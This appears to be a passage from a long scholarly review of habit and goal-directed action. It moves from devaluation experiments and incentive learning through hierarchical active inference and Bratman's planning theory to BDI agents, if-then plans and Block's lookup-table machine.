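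Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the two earlier teams. In both sets, people whose liking for the devalued snack had fallen less, relative to the other snack, tended to change their behaviour less. But the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28, so differences in liking explain a small part of why some people kept pressing and others didn't. How much their hunger had fallen did not predict who did. Another possible reason for the better results with money is that a warning about losing it makes people more careful and helps them override a habit they do have. The study makes a strong case that the snack test mislabels some goal-directed people, but it cannot show that nobody in those experiments had formed a habit.

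### Looking for the habit itself

Most of these tests infer habit from the absence of an effect. If devaluing the outcome does not change an animal's behavior, the experimenter concludes that it acted from habit, although it may have been confused or have planned badly. Turner and Balleine wanted positive evidence that a particular stimulus controlled a particular response.

Twenty rats were trained with two levers and two signals, each a combination of sound and light. Only the left lever delivered food during one signal and only the right during the other, with the signals swapped for some rats. Both levers gave the same sucrose pellets, so a rat choosing by the food alone would have no reason to prefer either. After six sessions, half the rats learned an aversion to the pellets. In a test without rewards, both groups pressed about equally often and strongly favoured the lever that matched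 the signal. The rats with the aversion still knew which lever went with which signal, but they did not take into account that they no longer wanted the pellets.

In a second experiment, one of the signals became unreliable, and pressing produced food on only half of its appearances. Rats with an aversion to the pellets then pressed less during that signal, but the aversion still did not affect their pressing during the reliable one. So the same rat could press one lever out of habit and the other to get the food. But the rats also matched lever to signal, though less strongly, when the signal was unreliable and their pressing was goal-directed. Control by a stimulus is therefore not enough to identify a habit, and the devaluation test is still necessary. Turner and Balleine also warn that illness may have spoiled the taste of the pellets, whereas the rats may have been pressing to relieve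 their hunger. If so, some of the apparent habit could be goal-directed.

With people, a better approach may be to make them respond before they can override the habit. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and his colleagues taught people which key to press for each of several pictures, then changed the correct key for some of the pictures. When people had to respond within 300 to 600 milliseconds, those with more practice on the old keys pressed them more often by mistake. With more time, the difference disappeared.

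Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, looked for the same effect without forcing people to hurry. Participants moved a figure through a small maze in three steps, pressing a key at each. An orange figure meant one set of rules, which people practised for 200 or 600 trials. A blue figure, introduced later, meant that the correct keys for two of the maze's four arms were swapped. In the test, orange and blue trials came in random order. The figure showed its colour only at the first step and then turned black, so people had to remember which rules applied until the third step, where the swapped keys mattered. They could press again if they thought they had made a mistake.

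Oh and Collins counted how often people pressed the key that would have been right for the other colour. They compared these slips in the two conditions with the index

(*S*_blue − *E*_blue/2) − (*S*_orange − *E*_orange/2)

where *S* is the rate of such slips and *E* is the rate of other errors, which gives an estimate of how many slips were just bad guesses. A higher index means that the well-practised orange rules intruded on blue trials more than the blue rules intruded on orange ones. In the main experiment, with 92 people, the index was higher after 600 training trials than after 200, but only for key presses in roughly the first second and a half. By two to three seconds the difference had largely gone, and both groups ended up about equally accurate.

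In this experiment, an old response persisted after the rules changed and became more persistent with practice, which the five experiments of 2018 had not found. The experiment also showed habit and plan operating in a single trial, when a participant pressed the old key and then corrected it using a rule she had held in mind since the first step. Because the value of a correct answer never changed, the experiment does not show that people will work for something they no longer want.

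## How does a need or desire select a plan?

Someone who knows how to make coffee can go all day without making any. Her plan covers how to make it, but not whether or when. Most people have hundreds of such plans in memory and carry out only one or two at a time. A theory of plans therefore also has to explain how a need, such as thirst, or a desire, such as the wish to seem polite, selects one plan and starts it.

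### Is an organism always executing a plan?

In a chapter on values, intentions and the execution of plans in their 1960 book, Miller, Galanter and Pribram argued that a living organism is always executing some Plan, and that when one ends another takes over. They therefore saw no need to treat a motive as a kind of fuel, as many psychologists then did. Clark Hull, for example, held that hunger, thirst and other needs feed a general drive, which energises whatever the animal has learned to do. For Miller, Galanter and Pribram, a theory of motivation has to explain why an organism is executing one Plan rather than another, but not why it acts at all.

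This may only move the gap that Guthrie found in Tolman's theory. *Images and Plans* itself warns that the gap from knowledge to action merely looks smaller than the one from stimulus to action. Suppose a thirsty rat at the fork of a Y-maze can carry out a plan to turn left or a plan to turn right, and the water is on the right. If the rat is always executing some plan, it will not stand there buried in thought, but it might turn left or start grooming. For the value of water to send it right, something has to compare what the two plans lead to and give control to the better one. The 1960 theory has no detailed mechanism for that, but it does make the problem smaller, since computer programs routinely switch from one set of instructions to another.

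Agre's complaint that the book finds Plans everywhere applies to this claim too. If the letter-writer stares out of the window, a theorist can credit her with a plan to rest. If she meets a neighbour on the way to the mailbox and stops to talk, the theorist can add a plan for chatting, although the neighbour's arrival started the conversation. Agre objected in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988) that theories of this kind treat improvisation and chance events as marginal.

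Motives also affect how fast an animal works, which a choice between plans seems to leave out. Niv (2007) distinguishes the directing effect of motivation from its energising effect, and proposes that the energising effect depends on the animal's overall rate of reward. A simple version of the reasoning starts with an action that takes τ seconds. Hurrying costs effort, say *C*/τ, but every second also costs the reward the animal could have been earning, *R̄*. The total cost, *C*/τ + *R̄*τ, is lowest when

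τ = √(*C*/*R̄*)

Hunger makes food worth more, which raises *R̄*. If *R̄* becomes four times as large, the animal should take half as long over each action, including actions that have nothing to do with food. This looks just like the effect of Hull's general drive, but the animal is choosing its speed, so no separate source of energy is needed to explain it. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the 1960 argument if choosing a plan includes choosing how fast to carry it out.

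### How one motive governs many movements

In *The Organization of Action*, the psychologist Randy Gallistel worked out a mechanism for this choice. The *Précis of Gallistel's The organization of action* (1981) describes three kinds of smallest unit of behaviour: reflexes; oscillators, which produce rhythms such as those of walking; and servomechanisms, which work by feedback, as a thermostat does. Higher units combine these into more complex behaviour by making some lower units readier to operate and others less ready, which Gallistel calls selective potentiation and depotentiation. The lower units determine the details of each movement.

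When something touches the top of a walking cat's paw, the response depends on which reflex the rhythm of walking has readied at that moment. If the leg is swinging forward, it bends and lifts over the obstacle. If the paw is on the ground bearing weight, the leg pushes down harder.

Motives can work similarly at a higher level, as students of animal behaviour had long argued. In spring, hormones make a male stickleback ready to fight, build a nest and court females. Which of these he does depends on what he meets. He fights when he meets a rival with a red belly, and the rival's behaviour partly determines whether he threatens, chases or bites. So one motive can lead to dozens of movements without containing a list of them. The wish to seem polite might make someone readier to write, telephone or apologise, and the open letter on her desk would then determine which she did.

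Readiness also differs from a command because a unit can be ready and still do nothing. A hungry animal doesn't chew when there is no food. A motive can therefore stay active without producing action until the right stimulus appears, much as activated schemas do in Norman and Shallice's theory of attention.

Gallistel's account is most convincing where evolution has settled which units serve which motive. It is less convincing for learned actions such as pressing a lever for food, since rats don't inherit a connection between hunger and levers. The précis leaves open how motivation connects to a learned picture of the world, and suggests studying this in animals as simple as the digger wasp, which has a representation of space. A wasp needs a different flight path each time she returns to her burrow from a new direction, and making certain units readier to act cannot by itself determine that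 path.

### Hunger and the taste of food

In 1992, Bernard Balleine tested whether hungrier rats work harder for food. *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) describes his experiments. He taught well-fed rats to press a lever for a food that was new to them, then made them hungry and tested them without giving them any food. Hunger had no detectable effect on how often they pressed, but rats that had eaten the new food while hungry before the test pressed significantly more.

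Likewise, rats that had learned to press while hungry pressed less when full only if they had already eaten the pellets while full. Balleine and Anthony Dickinson call this incentive learning. An animal learns how much a food or drink is worth when it is hungry, thirsty or full by consuming it in that state.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay looked for the same effect with thirst. For six days, their rats alternated between free access to water and 22.5 hours without it. Half drank a flavoured sugar or starch solution when thirsty, and the other half drank it when they had water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while they had free access to water. They drank it twice more, again either thirsty or not, and then had a 20-minute test without rewards.

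Thirsty rats pressed the most if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. If they had drunk it only when they were not thirsty, they pressed no more than rats with free water. When presses earned the solution again, the two thirsty groups worked about equally hard for it, so both found it about as rewarding. Each group had only seven rats, and the key statistical result barely passed the usual threshold.

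Lopez and Paredes-Olay strengthened the case with a further experiment on 16 rats. Each rat drank one solution when thirsty and another when not, then learned to press a different lever for each solution. When the rats were made thirsty and offered both levers without rewards, they favoured the lever that had produced the solution they had drunk when thirsty. A general drive cannot explain this preference, because a rat is equally thirsty whichever lever it presses.

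This is how a planner would behave if it stored a separate value for the food in each state:

value of pressing = *P*(food | press) × *v*(food, state)

*P* is the chance that a press brings food, and *v* is the value the animal has learned to give that food in its present state. Suppose *P* is 0.8, and the food is worth 2 to a full rat and 10 to a hungry one. A rat that has eaten the food only when full has learned only the value of 2, so when it becomes hungry it still values pressing at 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. One meal while hungry can raise that to 0.8 × 10 = 8. A cached value for the lever would not change, because the lever is absent during the meal.

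This account supplies much of what Guthrie found missing. Hunger changes how much the animal wants a particular outcome, and the animal acts on that want by using what it knows about how to get it. Balleine's rats also show that an animal can have a need without the matching desire, since they needed food but did not yet want that particular food any more than before.

Spence and Lippitt's rats tended to choose correctly the first time they were hungry or thirsty in the Y-maze, which seems to contradict this. But they had presumably eaten ordinary food when hungry and drunk water when thirsty many times before, whereas Balleine's food was new. The same reasoning explains why experimenters can devalue a snack by letting people eat their fill of it, since the meal both makes them full and lets them taste the snack while full.

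### When a need acts without a new taste

In one well-known experiment, rats needed no such experience. A small stick appeared in the cage along with a spray of extremely salty water, and the rats learned to dislike the stick. The experimenters then injected chemicals that made the rats feel severely short of salt, a state they had never been in. When the stick next appeared, without the spray, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts this result with the results on levers.

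*Motivational control of goal-directed action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) offers a way to reconcile these findings by proposing that needs influence behaviour through two processes. Signals that an animal associates with an outcome can become more or less attractive as soon as the animal's needs change, even if it has never had that outcome in its new state. Choosing an action for the sake of its outcome, however, requires incentive learning. The stick signalled salt, but the rats had not learned to gnaw it to get salt. On this account, a sudden change in behaviour when an animal becomes hungry is not good evidence of a plan to get food.

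The amount of training matters too. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson, Balleine and their colleagues again found that, after moderate training, full rats pressed less than hungry ones only if they had already eaten the pellets when full. After long training, a few such meals made no clear difference, and full rats pressed somewhat less either way. This could mean that hunger acts directly on habits. But when the rats had more experience of eating the pellets while full, that experience again reduced their pressing, even after long training. They may have needed more evidence to revise a value they had learned over hundreds of presses.

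Researchers also disagree about whether an animal made ill by a food must taste it again before working less for it. Dickinson and Balleine found that rats had to, but Robert Rescorla reported experiments in the early 1990s that called this into question. Incentive learning is therefore well established for changes in hunger and thirst, but may not be necessary for every change in what an animal wants.

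### From a valued outcome to an action

Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, propose how an animal's needs might select its actions. In their account, the amygdala assigns value to things according to the animal's current needs, and the hippocampus assigns value to new things. The nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, combines these values on a single scale and then helps select one of the possible outcomes that the prefrontal cortex represents. That outcome becomes the goal and activates the actions the animal has learned will bring it about.

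In this account, an animal chooses a goal before it chooses an action. This makes the search easier because the animal need not evaluate every action it could take. Novelty also has value, so an animal that is well fed and rested still has a reason to act. Any theory in which organisms never stop acting has to explain why such an animal acts.

Mannella and colleagues point out that rats need the nucleus accumbens to choose between two levers according to the current value of the food each one delivers, and part of the amygdala for devaluation to affect their behaviour. Aaron Gruber and Robert McDonald place goal selection in the dorsomedial striatum instead, and think the accumbens mainly affects how vigorously an animal acts. The two-lever experiments count against their view of the accumbens, since a rat that had lost only vigour should press both levers less but still prefer the one that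 delivers the food it now values more.

### Hierarchical active inference

In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018) try to bring motives and nested plans into one theory. Active inference starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction turns out wrong, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. A goal is an outcome that the brain's model treats as highly probable in advance. For instance, if someone's model gives a high probability to having enough food in her stomach, an empty stomach counts as an error, which she reduces by eating.

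Their example is a diner deciding whether to have dessert. She has to consider how to get it and whether she wants it, and each question arises at three levels:

| Level | How could she get dessert? | Does she want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | the cake is within reach | she is hungry |
| General rule | in a restaurant, one asks the waiter | she is on a diet |
| Today's circumstances | today there is a buffet | today is her birthday |

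The planning hierarchy, which Pezzulo and colleagues call the control hierarchy, deals with the middle column. Each level sends goals to the one below and receives reports of progress from it. For example, the goal "dine in a restaurant" becomes a sequence of reading the menu, calling the waiter and ordering. The motivational hierarchy deals with the right-hand column. At each level, it sends the planning hierarchy a weight, called a precision, which determines how strongly a goal influences the levels below.

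In a simplified version, suppose the diner's preference for cake has a strength of 2 and her preference for keeping to her diet a strength of 3. The motivational hierarchy multiplies these by the precisions γ_cake and γ_diet. The probability that she eats the cake is then

*P*(cake) = exp(2γ_cake) / [exp(2γ_cake) + exp(3γ_diet)]

If both precisions are 1, the probability that she eats it is about 27%. If her birthday halves γ_diet, the probability rises to about 62%, even though her two preferences and her knowledge of how to get cake haven't changed.

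Precision resembles Gallistel's readiness but has a numerical value. It would also provide a way to delay a goal in Powers's hierarchy of targets. If the goal of an empty letter tray has a precision near zero until after lunch, the full tray has almost no effect all morning. This doesn't explain how the motivational hierarchy detects that lunch is over.

Influence also runs the other way, because progress towards a goal makes success seem more likely, which raises the precision of the plan and strengthens it further. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that this is why a task can be hard to start and then hard to give up, even for a small reward. They also suggest that long practice gives the lower levels too much precision, so that they stop responding to the higher levels and the person carries on out of habit even after the outcome has lost its value.

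These explanations cover facts that psychologists already knew, and the 2018 article reports no new experiment. Its worked example is a simulated game with 16 turns. The player can accept a low offer or wait, hoping that a high one will replace it before it disappears. In one run, the player accepted the high offer at the tenth choice, and the precision of its plans rose. In another, the low offer disappeared at the fifth choice, and precision fell. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that the game is not explicitly hierarchical. It therefore does not test the three levels or the exchange between motives and plans.

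The article cites brain findings that fit the scheme, such as stronger connections between two frontal regions when people restrain an impulse, but most theories with higher and lower levels of control would predict something similar. A better test would change how much someone cares about a goal at one level without changing her beliefs about how to reach it, then check whether the goal's influence on the level below changes as the theory predicts. The article lists this use of precision among its open questions. *Dynamic planning in hierarchical active inference* (2024), which models tool use, notes that the field still lacked a comprehensive account of how to plan realistic actions in changing surroundings.

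The main objection to the theory is to its treatment of desire as a kind of prediction. If an animal acts only to avoid surprise, it could sit in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. Colin Klein's *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018) discusses this puzzle as a difficulty in accounting for motivation. Defenders reply that an animal's model predicts that it will be fed, so starving in the dark would surprise it greatly. But this prediction does not behave like an ordinary belief. A starving animal with good evidence that no food is coming should revise the prediction, but instead it keeps looking for food.

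The mathematics does not settle the matter, because anyone can rewrite any set of desires as probabilities. If *U*(*o*) is how much an agent wants outcome *o*, then

ln *P*(*o*) = *U*(*o*) − ln Σ exp *U*

where the sum covers all the possible outcomes. The last term is the same for every outcome, so it never affects which one the agent prefers. Calling wants probabilities therefore predicts nothing new about behaviour by itself.

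The theory also has to keep these probabilities separate from the agent's actual expectations. The letter-writer may think it unlikely that she will empty the tray today and still want to. A model of her needs one set of probabilities for the outcomes she prefers and another for what she expects from each plan. These look very much like desire and belief, and Pezzulo and colleagues leave open whether their scheme replaces that distinction or maps onto it.

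## How does a plan made now control action later?

Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), argues that people have intentions, which are more than combinations of desire and belief. In his theory, an intention is a commitment to a plan. It resists reconsideration and shapes later reasoning, so a decision made on Friday can still guide action on Sunday. Wants and beliefs can change within hours, and if they alone controlled action, the person would have to make the decision again on Sunday. For example, a man who merely wants to play basketball this afternoon still has to weigh that against whatever else he wants. Once he intends to play, he normally treats the matter as settled and goes when the afternoon comes.

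### A trip planned in outline

Bratman's main example is his plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it doesn't yet include when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport. It is also hierarchical because those details will be means to catching the flight.

Given this intention, he has to work out how to reach the airport. He could take a limousine in the afternoon, or a bus or taxi later. But he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine without considering its merits. He then weighs the speed and convenience of the taxi against the cost of the bus. He settles on a taxi at six, and when he sees that it is six, he normally goes and gets one.

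This reasoning has to meet two requirements. Means-end coherence requires him to have filled in at least as much of the plan as he believes is necessary by now. He can leave the question of the airport open on Friday, but he has to settle it by Sunday evening. Consistency requires that he could carry out all his plans together if his beliefs were true.

A plan that leaves details open is easier to keep consistent with other plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), give the example of someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch. This plan conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the payment method open, because she could use a credit card.

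People don't intend everything they expect their plans to bring about. *Practical Reasoning Agents*, a set of slides for Michael Wooldridge's textbook on multiagent systems, gives the example of a dental patient who expects pain but doesn't intend it. She looks for another appointment if the dentist cancels, but she doesn't seek out pain if the treatment turns out to be painless.

### Why decide in advance?

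Bratman gives two main reasons for making plans. People often have little time to think when they need to act, and they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities. For example, his wife can arrange to meet his plane only if he has decided which flight he will take.

Neither benefit would last if he kept reopening the decision. If he learned on Sunday that his flight had been cancelled, he would have to reconsider, because he cannot rationally intend what he believes he can't do. He would have no need to reconsider if he merely found another reason to go home. A cheaper flight later that evening is a less clear case. It might change his mind, but he would have to check the details, call his wife and rearrange the evening.

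Suppose he values the saving at 10 and counts the trouble of changing his plans as a loss of 15. If he had no plan yet, he would choose the later flight, but now he does better to keep the one he has. An earlier intention can therefore affect what it is reasonable to do now, even when the reasons that led to it no longer favour it.

The traveler can't make this calculation every time something changes, because it would take nearly as long as reconsidering. Bratman thinks people usually rely on habits of reconsidering in response to some kinds of news and ignoring others. He judges these habits by their long-run effects, including whether they make someone a reliable partner. If a good habit leads the traveler to ignore the cheaper flight, then ignoring it is reasonable, even if reconsidering would have turned out better this time.

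### Is it irrational to stick to a plan?

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had raised a similar problem for moral rules. If the only reason to follow a rule is that doing so has good consequences, it is hard to see why anyone should follow it when breaking it would clearly be better. Smart called following it anyway "superstitious rule-worship". Sticking to a plan against the balance of reasons looks like the same mistake.

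Bratman replies that his defence of habit doesn't cover obvious cases. If someone finds it obvious that reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change, and he has no special reason to distrust his judgement, he must reconsider. For instance, if the airline offers the traveller a thousand dollars to take the later flight, he can't defend refusing by saying that he usually sticks to his plans.

This reply has a drawback, as Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill but do no lasting harm. In Edward McClennen's version, a machine also tests whether she is capable of carrying out the intention. She will know whether she has the money before it is time to drink. By then she will have no reason to drink, and she can predict this at midnight, so she cannot pass the test.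 McClennen argues that she should adopt a policy of sticking to such plans, which would win her the million dollars. Bratman disagrees, because in the afternoon she would clearly see that drinking was pointless.

However, he suggests that McClennen's approach may suit artificial agents. A designer can compare policies by their long-run results and build in the best one, without justifying each act separately. But this avoids Smart's objection only as long as the machine does not itself ask why it should follow the policy.

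Other critics, including Hugh McCann, Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, have questioned whether people have any reason to keep their plans consistent and coherent for its own sake. Kolodny describes the worry as one about "psychic tidiness". In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) accepts that the general usefulness of planning doesn't fully explain why its norms apply in a particular case. He adds that they reflect what it takes for a planner to govern her own life, both at a given time and over time. This helps explain what is wrong with dropping plans for no reason, but it may not persuade someone who doesn't care about governing her life this way.

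Intentions may not need to be a separate state of mind either. Boella (2002), in *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents*, explains commitment using only beliefs, desires and the cost of further planning. A rough plan has a range of possible values, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*. The agent scores it as

α*u* + (1 − α)*l*

where a low α expresses dislike of uncertainty. Working out more details narrows the range but takes time, which lowers both limits.

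Suppose a plan for getting to the airport is worth between 4 and 10, and α is 0.3. Its score is 5.8. More planning would narrow the range to between 5 and 9, but the delay would lower both values by 1, leaving a range of 4 to 8 and a score of 5.2. The agent therefore stops planning and acts on the plan it has. This looks like commitment, although the agent has only decided that more planning isn't worth the delay. The model explains well why someone stops looking for a better plan, but it explains less well why his wife should rely on the plan he has.

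### Plans in an artificial agent

The 1988 article used this theory to outline a design for artificial agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, now known as BDI agents. Bratman and colleagues distinguish the plans an agent has adopted from its plan library, which contains recipes it knows but may not be using. One process searches for ways to fill gaps in adopted plans, while another searches for opportunities and threats when the surroundings change. Both propose options, and a filter blocks those that conflict with adopted plans. The agent then weighs the remaining options.

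A filter that always blocked options that conflict with the agent's plan would make the agent rigid, so a second mechanism can override it. This mechanism contains a list of conditions important enough to make the agent reconsider its plan. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan in light of a conflicting option, and bold when it keeps to the plan.

Their example is Rosie, a robot that sets out to repair a computer display and brings a new picture tube:

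| What Rosie finds | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | reconsiders | turns it up, saving far more than the thinking cost |
| The old tube can be repaired | reconsiders | repairs it, but gains less than the thinking cost |
| The old tube can be repaired but won't last | reconsiders | replaces it anyway, so the thinking gained nothing |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the new one | carries on | loses nothing |
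| The spare is slightly better and easy to compare | carries on | misses a worthwhile gain |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing would delay important work | carries on | is right not to stop |

No setting of the override avoids every mistake. If Rosie reconsiders less often, it wastes less time but misses more opportunities. An agent that stopped to think only when thinking would lead to a worthwhile change wouldn't need to think at all, because it could switch whenever it stopped.

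*Practical Reasoning Agents* sets out how such an agent runs:

1. Observe the world and update beliefs.
2. List the options, given current beliefs and intentions.
3. Choose among them and put the chosen ones in the intention store.
4. Make a plan for achieving those intentions.
5. Carry out the next action, then observe and update beliefs again.
6. Run a quick test of whether to reconsider. If the answer is yes, repeat steps 2 and 3.
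7. If the plan will no longer work, make a new one.
8. Return to step 5, unless the plan is finished or the agent believes it has achieved its intentions or cannot achieve them. In those cases, return to step 1.

The intention store preserves a decision over time. The agent's beliefs change on each pass through the loop, but its intentions stay the same unless the test in step 6 leads the agent to reconsider them.

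An agent with blind commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. One with single-minded commitment also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible. The slides illustrate a weakness of this rule with Willie, a household robot. Its owner asks for his last bottle of beer. Willie fetches it, smashes it on the way back, and leaves. The robot has followed its rule, because the intention can no longer be achieved. The agent therefore needs a reason not to make its own goals impossible, as well as a rule for dropping intentions.

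According to *Planning Agents*, the first working BDI system was PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. Each PRS recipe specifies a goal, when the recipe applies, and a series of steps that may include further goals. To put one block on another, for example, PRS first adopts the goals of clearing both blocks. It can start on a recipe before it has worked out how to achieve the later goals, just as the traveller books a flight before choosing a taxi. But its options come only from its library of recipes, so an agent with no recipes has no options.

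### How often should an agent reconsider?

In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Pollack and Ringuette described a simulated robot in an unpredictable world, both of which experimenters can adjust. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version in 1991. Their robot crossed a grid to reach holes that appeared and disappeared, scoring points for those it reached in time. They varied the rate of change, γ, or how fast the world runs compared with the robot. A bold robot never reconsidered before finishing its plan, while a cautious one reconsidered after every action.

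According to *Practical Reasoning Agents*, bold robots did better when γ was low because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When γ was high, cautious robots tended to do better because they could abandon holes that had disappeared and take advantage of new ones.

The cost of planning matters too, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose every hole is eight steps away and each step takes one unit of time. The bold robot plans once and discovers that a hole has gone only when it arrives. The cautious robot plans before every step, and if the hole disappears it notices at once and chooses another. A single-minded robot plans once per hole, but also notices at once if the hole disappears. On average, they reach this many holes in 100 units of time:

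| Time to make a plan | Average life of a hole | Bold | Cautious | Single-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 10.2 | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

When planning is quick, the cautious robot overtakes the bold one as the world speeds up, as in the experiments. When planning is slow, the cautious robot does worse than the bold one at both speeds. The single-minded robot does best in every case, because checking whether a hole still exists takes it no time. The calculation leaves out the chance that a nearer hole will appear, which would favour the cautious robot. Even so, a quick test for when to reconsider can help more than a general policy of boldness or caution.

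### If-then plans

People often form an intention and then fail to act on it, even though they haven't changed their minds. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a remedy called an implementation intention, or if-then plan. An example is "If I feel hungry in the office, then I will go to the grocery store and buy a salad." Gollwitzer and Oettingen say that with such a plan, a situation the person chose in advance controls the start of the action.

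In *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026) require an if-then plan to have a cue that the person can perceive, a response she can make immediately, and a clear link between them. "Go for a run on Thursday at six" is detailed but does not qualify, because she may not see or feel anything at six that reminds her to run. The traveller might do better with "when my friend gets up to leave, I will call a taxi" than with "take a taxi at six".

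*The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) describes two ways in which laboratory studies suggest if-then plans work. The plan makes the cue easier to notice and remember, and it links the cue to the response so that the response starts quickly and with little thought. In Kristian Hammond's model, described earlier, recognising the right conditions brings back a suspended goal, which the agent then weighs against its other goals. In an if-then plan, the cue is meant to bring back the response itself, so that the agent doesn't have to weigh its goals first.

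Newer estimates of how well such plans work are mostly lower than early ones. Researchers usually report the difference between people with and without a plan in standard deviations. A 2006 analysis of 94 studies found a difference of 0.65, which would put the average person with a plan ahead of about 74% of those without one. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024), in *The when and how of planning*, analysed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Effects were larger when people used the if-then form, rehearsed the plan and strongly wanted the goal. In children, Breitwieser and Reinelt found an average effect of 0.31 across 42 studies, although results varied widely between studies.

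The newest analysis, which Melum and Martiny-Huenger published in April 2026, is stricter. It covers only adults' fruit and vegetable consumption, and only trials that also encouraged the control group to eat more of them. In 12 comparisons with 2,399 people, those with if-then plans ate 0.29 more portions a day, or about 23 grams (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.48 portions). The effect is small, but making the plan takes only a few minutes. Because all the trials relied on people's own reports of what they ate, the effect could partly reflect what they thought they should say.

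### Does an if-then plan create a habit?

Gollwitzer has called the result an "instant habit". If that is right, someone with an if-then plan should keep responding to the cue even when she no longer wants the outcome. Van Timmeren and de Wit (2022), in *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, tested this with a game in which different vans delivered different kinds of ice cream. Players gained points by pressing a key for some kinds and lost points by pressing it for others. Some players rehearsed plans about the vans, such as "If I see this van, then I will press." Others rehearsed which ice creams to press for. The values of some ice creams then changed, and a banner hid what each van was delivering.

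If-then plans helped players learn, but later made them less accurate whether or not an ice cream's value had changed. A habit should have reduced accuracy only when the value had changed. Van Timmeren and de Wit suggest that players who concentrated on the vans had learned less about which ice cream each van delivered.

Van Timmeren, O'Doherty and colleagues, in *Can the Brain Strategically Go on Automatic Pilot?* (2023), changed the training to help players learn this better, and tested 41 people in a brain scanner. If-then plans again made players more accurate early in training, and slightly faster (365 milliseconds compared with 374). The researchers found no sign that the plans made players less flexible when values changed, but the evidence for this is only moderate. It favoured no effect by about four to one on trials where players should have held back, and by less than two to one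 on trials where they should have pressed.

In *Nothing Will Stop Me?*, Legrand, Bieleke and colleagues penalized people for carrying out a plan. Those with if-then plans carried on when the penalty was a delay or an unpleasant noise, but stopped when they lost money. This pattern resembles the stability that Bratman recommends. But a habit could also explain it, because punishment weakens habits too.

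If-then plans can also help people resist responses they have already learned, though not reliably. In *An experimental investigation of breaking learnt habits with verbal implementation intentions*, these plans helped people stop responding for abstract rewards that had lost their value, but not for snacks.

These results make it hard to divide actions neatly into those controlled by a stimulus and those controlled by a goal. When the traveller reaches for his phone as his friend stands up, the cue determines when he acts, and he may not be thinking about San Francisco. But he linked the cue to the action because of his flight. The ice-cream experiments suggest that he could leave the phone in his pocket if the airline had cancelled the flight an hour earlier. However, players who had to decide within half a second often pressed the old key anyway, with or without an if-then plan.

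## Could a mapping from inputs to actions pursue goals of many steps?

An if-then plan fixes one response to one situation in advance. Someone with unlimited time could write such a rule for every situation she might meet and follow the list without planning anything. Whether she could complete a task of many steps this way depends on how much information each rule uses.

### Present input, history and goal

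Suppose a machine receives one of 10 possible inputs at each of 20 steps. The size of a full table of its responses depends on what the machine uses to choose an action:

| The action depends on | Entries in the table |
|---|---|
| the present input | 10 |
| all the inputs so far | about 10²⁰ |
| all the inputs so far and a stated goal | about 10²⁰ for each goal |

The smallest table is a stimulus-response mapping, which gives the same action whenever the input is the same. It fails at tasks like typing "even" with eyes shut, where the feel of pressing "e" must lead to "v" the first time and "n" the second. A table that maps histories to actions can do this, because the histories differ. It can also make a machine go to its desk after lunch because of something that happened at breakfast. If the table also takes a stated goal as input, the same history can lead to different actions, depending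 on what someone has asked for.

At one byte per entry, a table of 10²⁰ entries would fill 100 million one-terabyte drives, but it would still be finite.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that has to hold a typed conversation with a judge for an hour. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a huge team could, in principle, list every string in which one party's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed string that begins with that sentence and types the string's second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds a string that begins with all three sentences so far and types the fourth. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would converse sensibly whatever the judge typed.

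The argument also covers movement. If a robot's eyes send it a series of black-and-white dot pictures, there are finitely many series of any given length, and programmers could list a sensible action for each. A table can therefore copy anything a planner does in a limited time with a limited range of inputs. It could even pass an outcome devaluation test if the programmers listed "do not press" as the action for the history in which pressing brought pellets and the pellets then brought sickness.

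Block answers the objection that every machine owes its intelligence to its designers by noting that a machine built to learn and solve problems would find its own solutions. By contrast, if the table machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun first. Likewise, any planning took place while the programmers were filling in the table.

A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show that it lacks intelligence, without appeal to its inner processes. For example, a judge might ask about this morning's news. But Block had already pointed out that an intelligent castaway would not know the news either. A judge can't expose the machine within the hour and the inputs that the table covers, so the reply depends on a test that goes beyond them.

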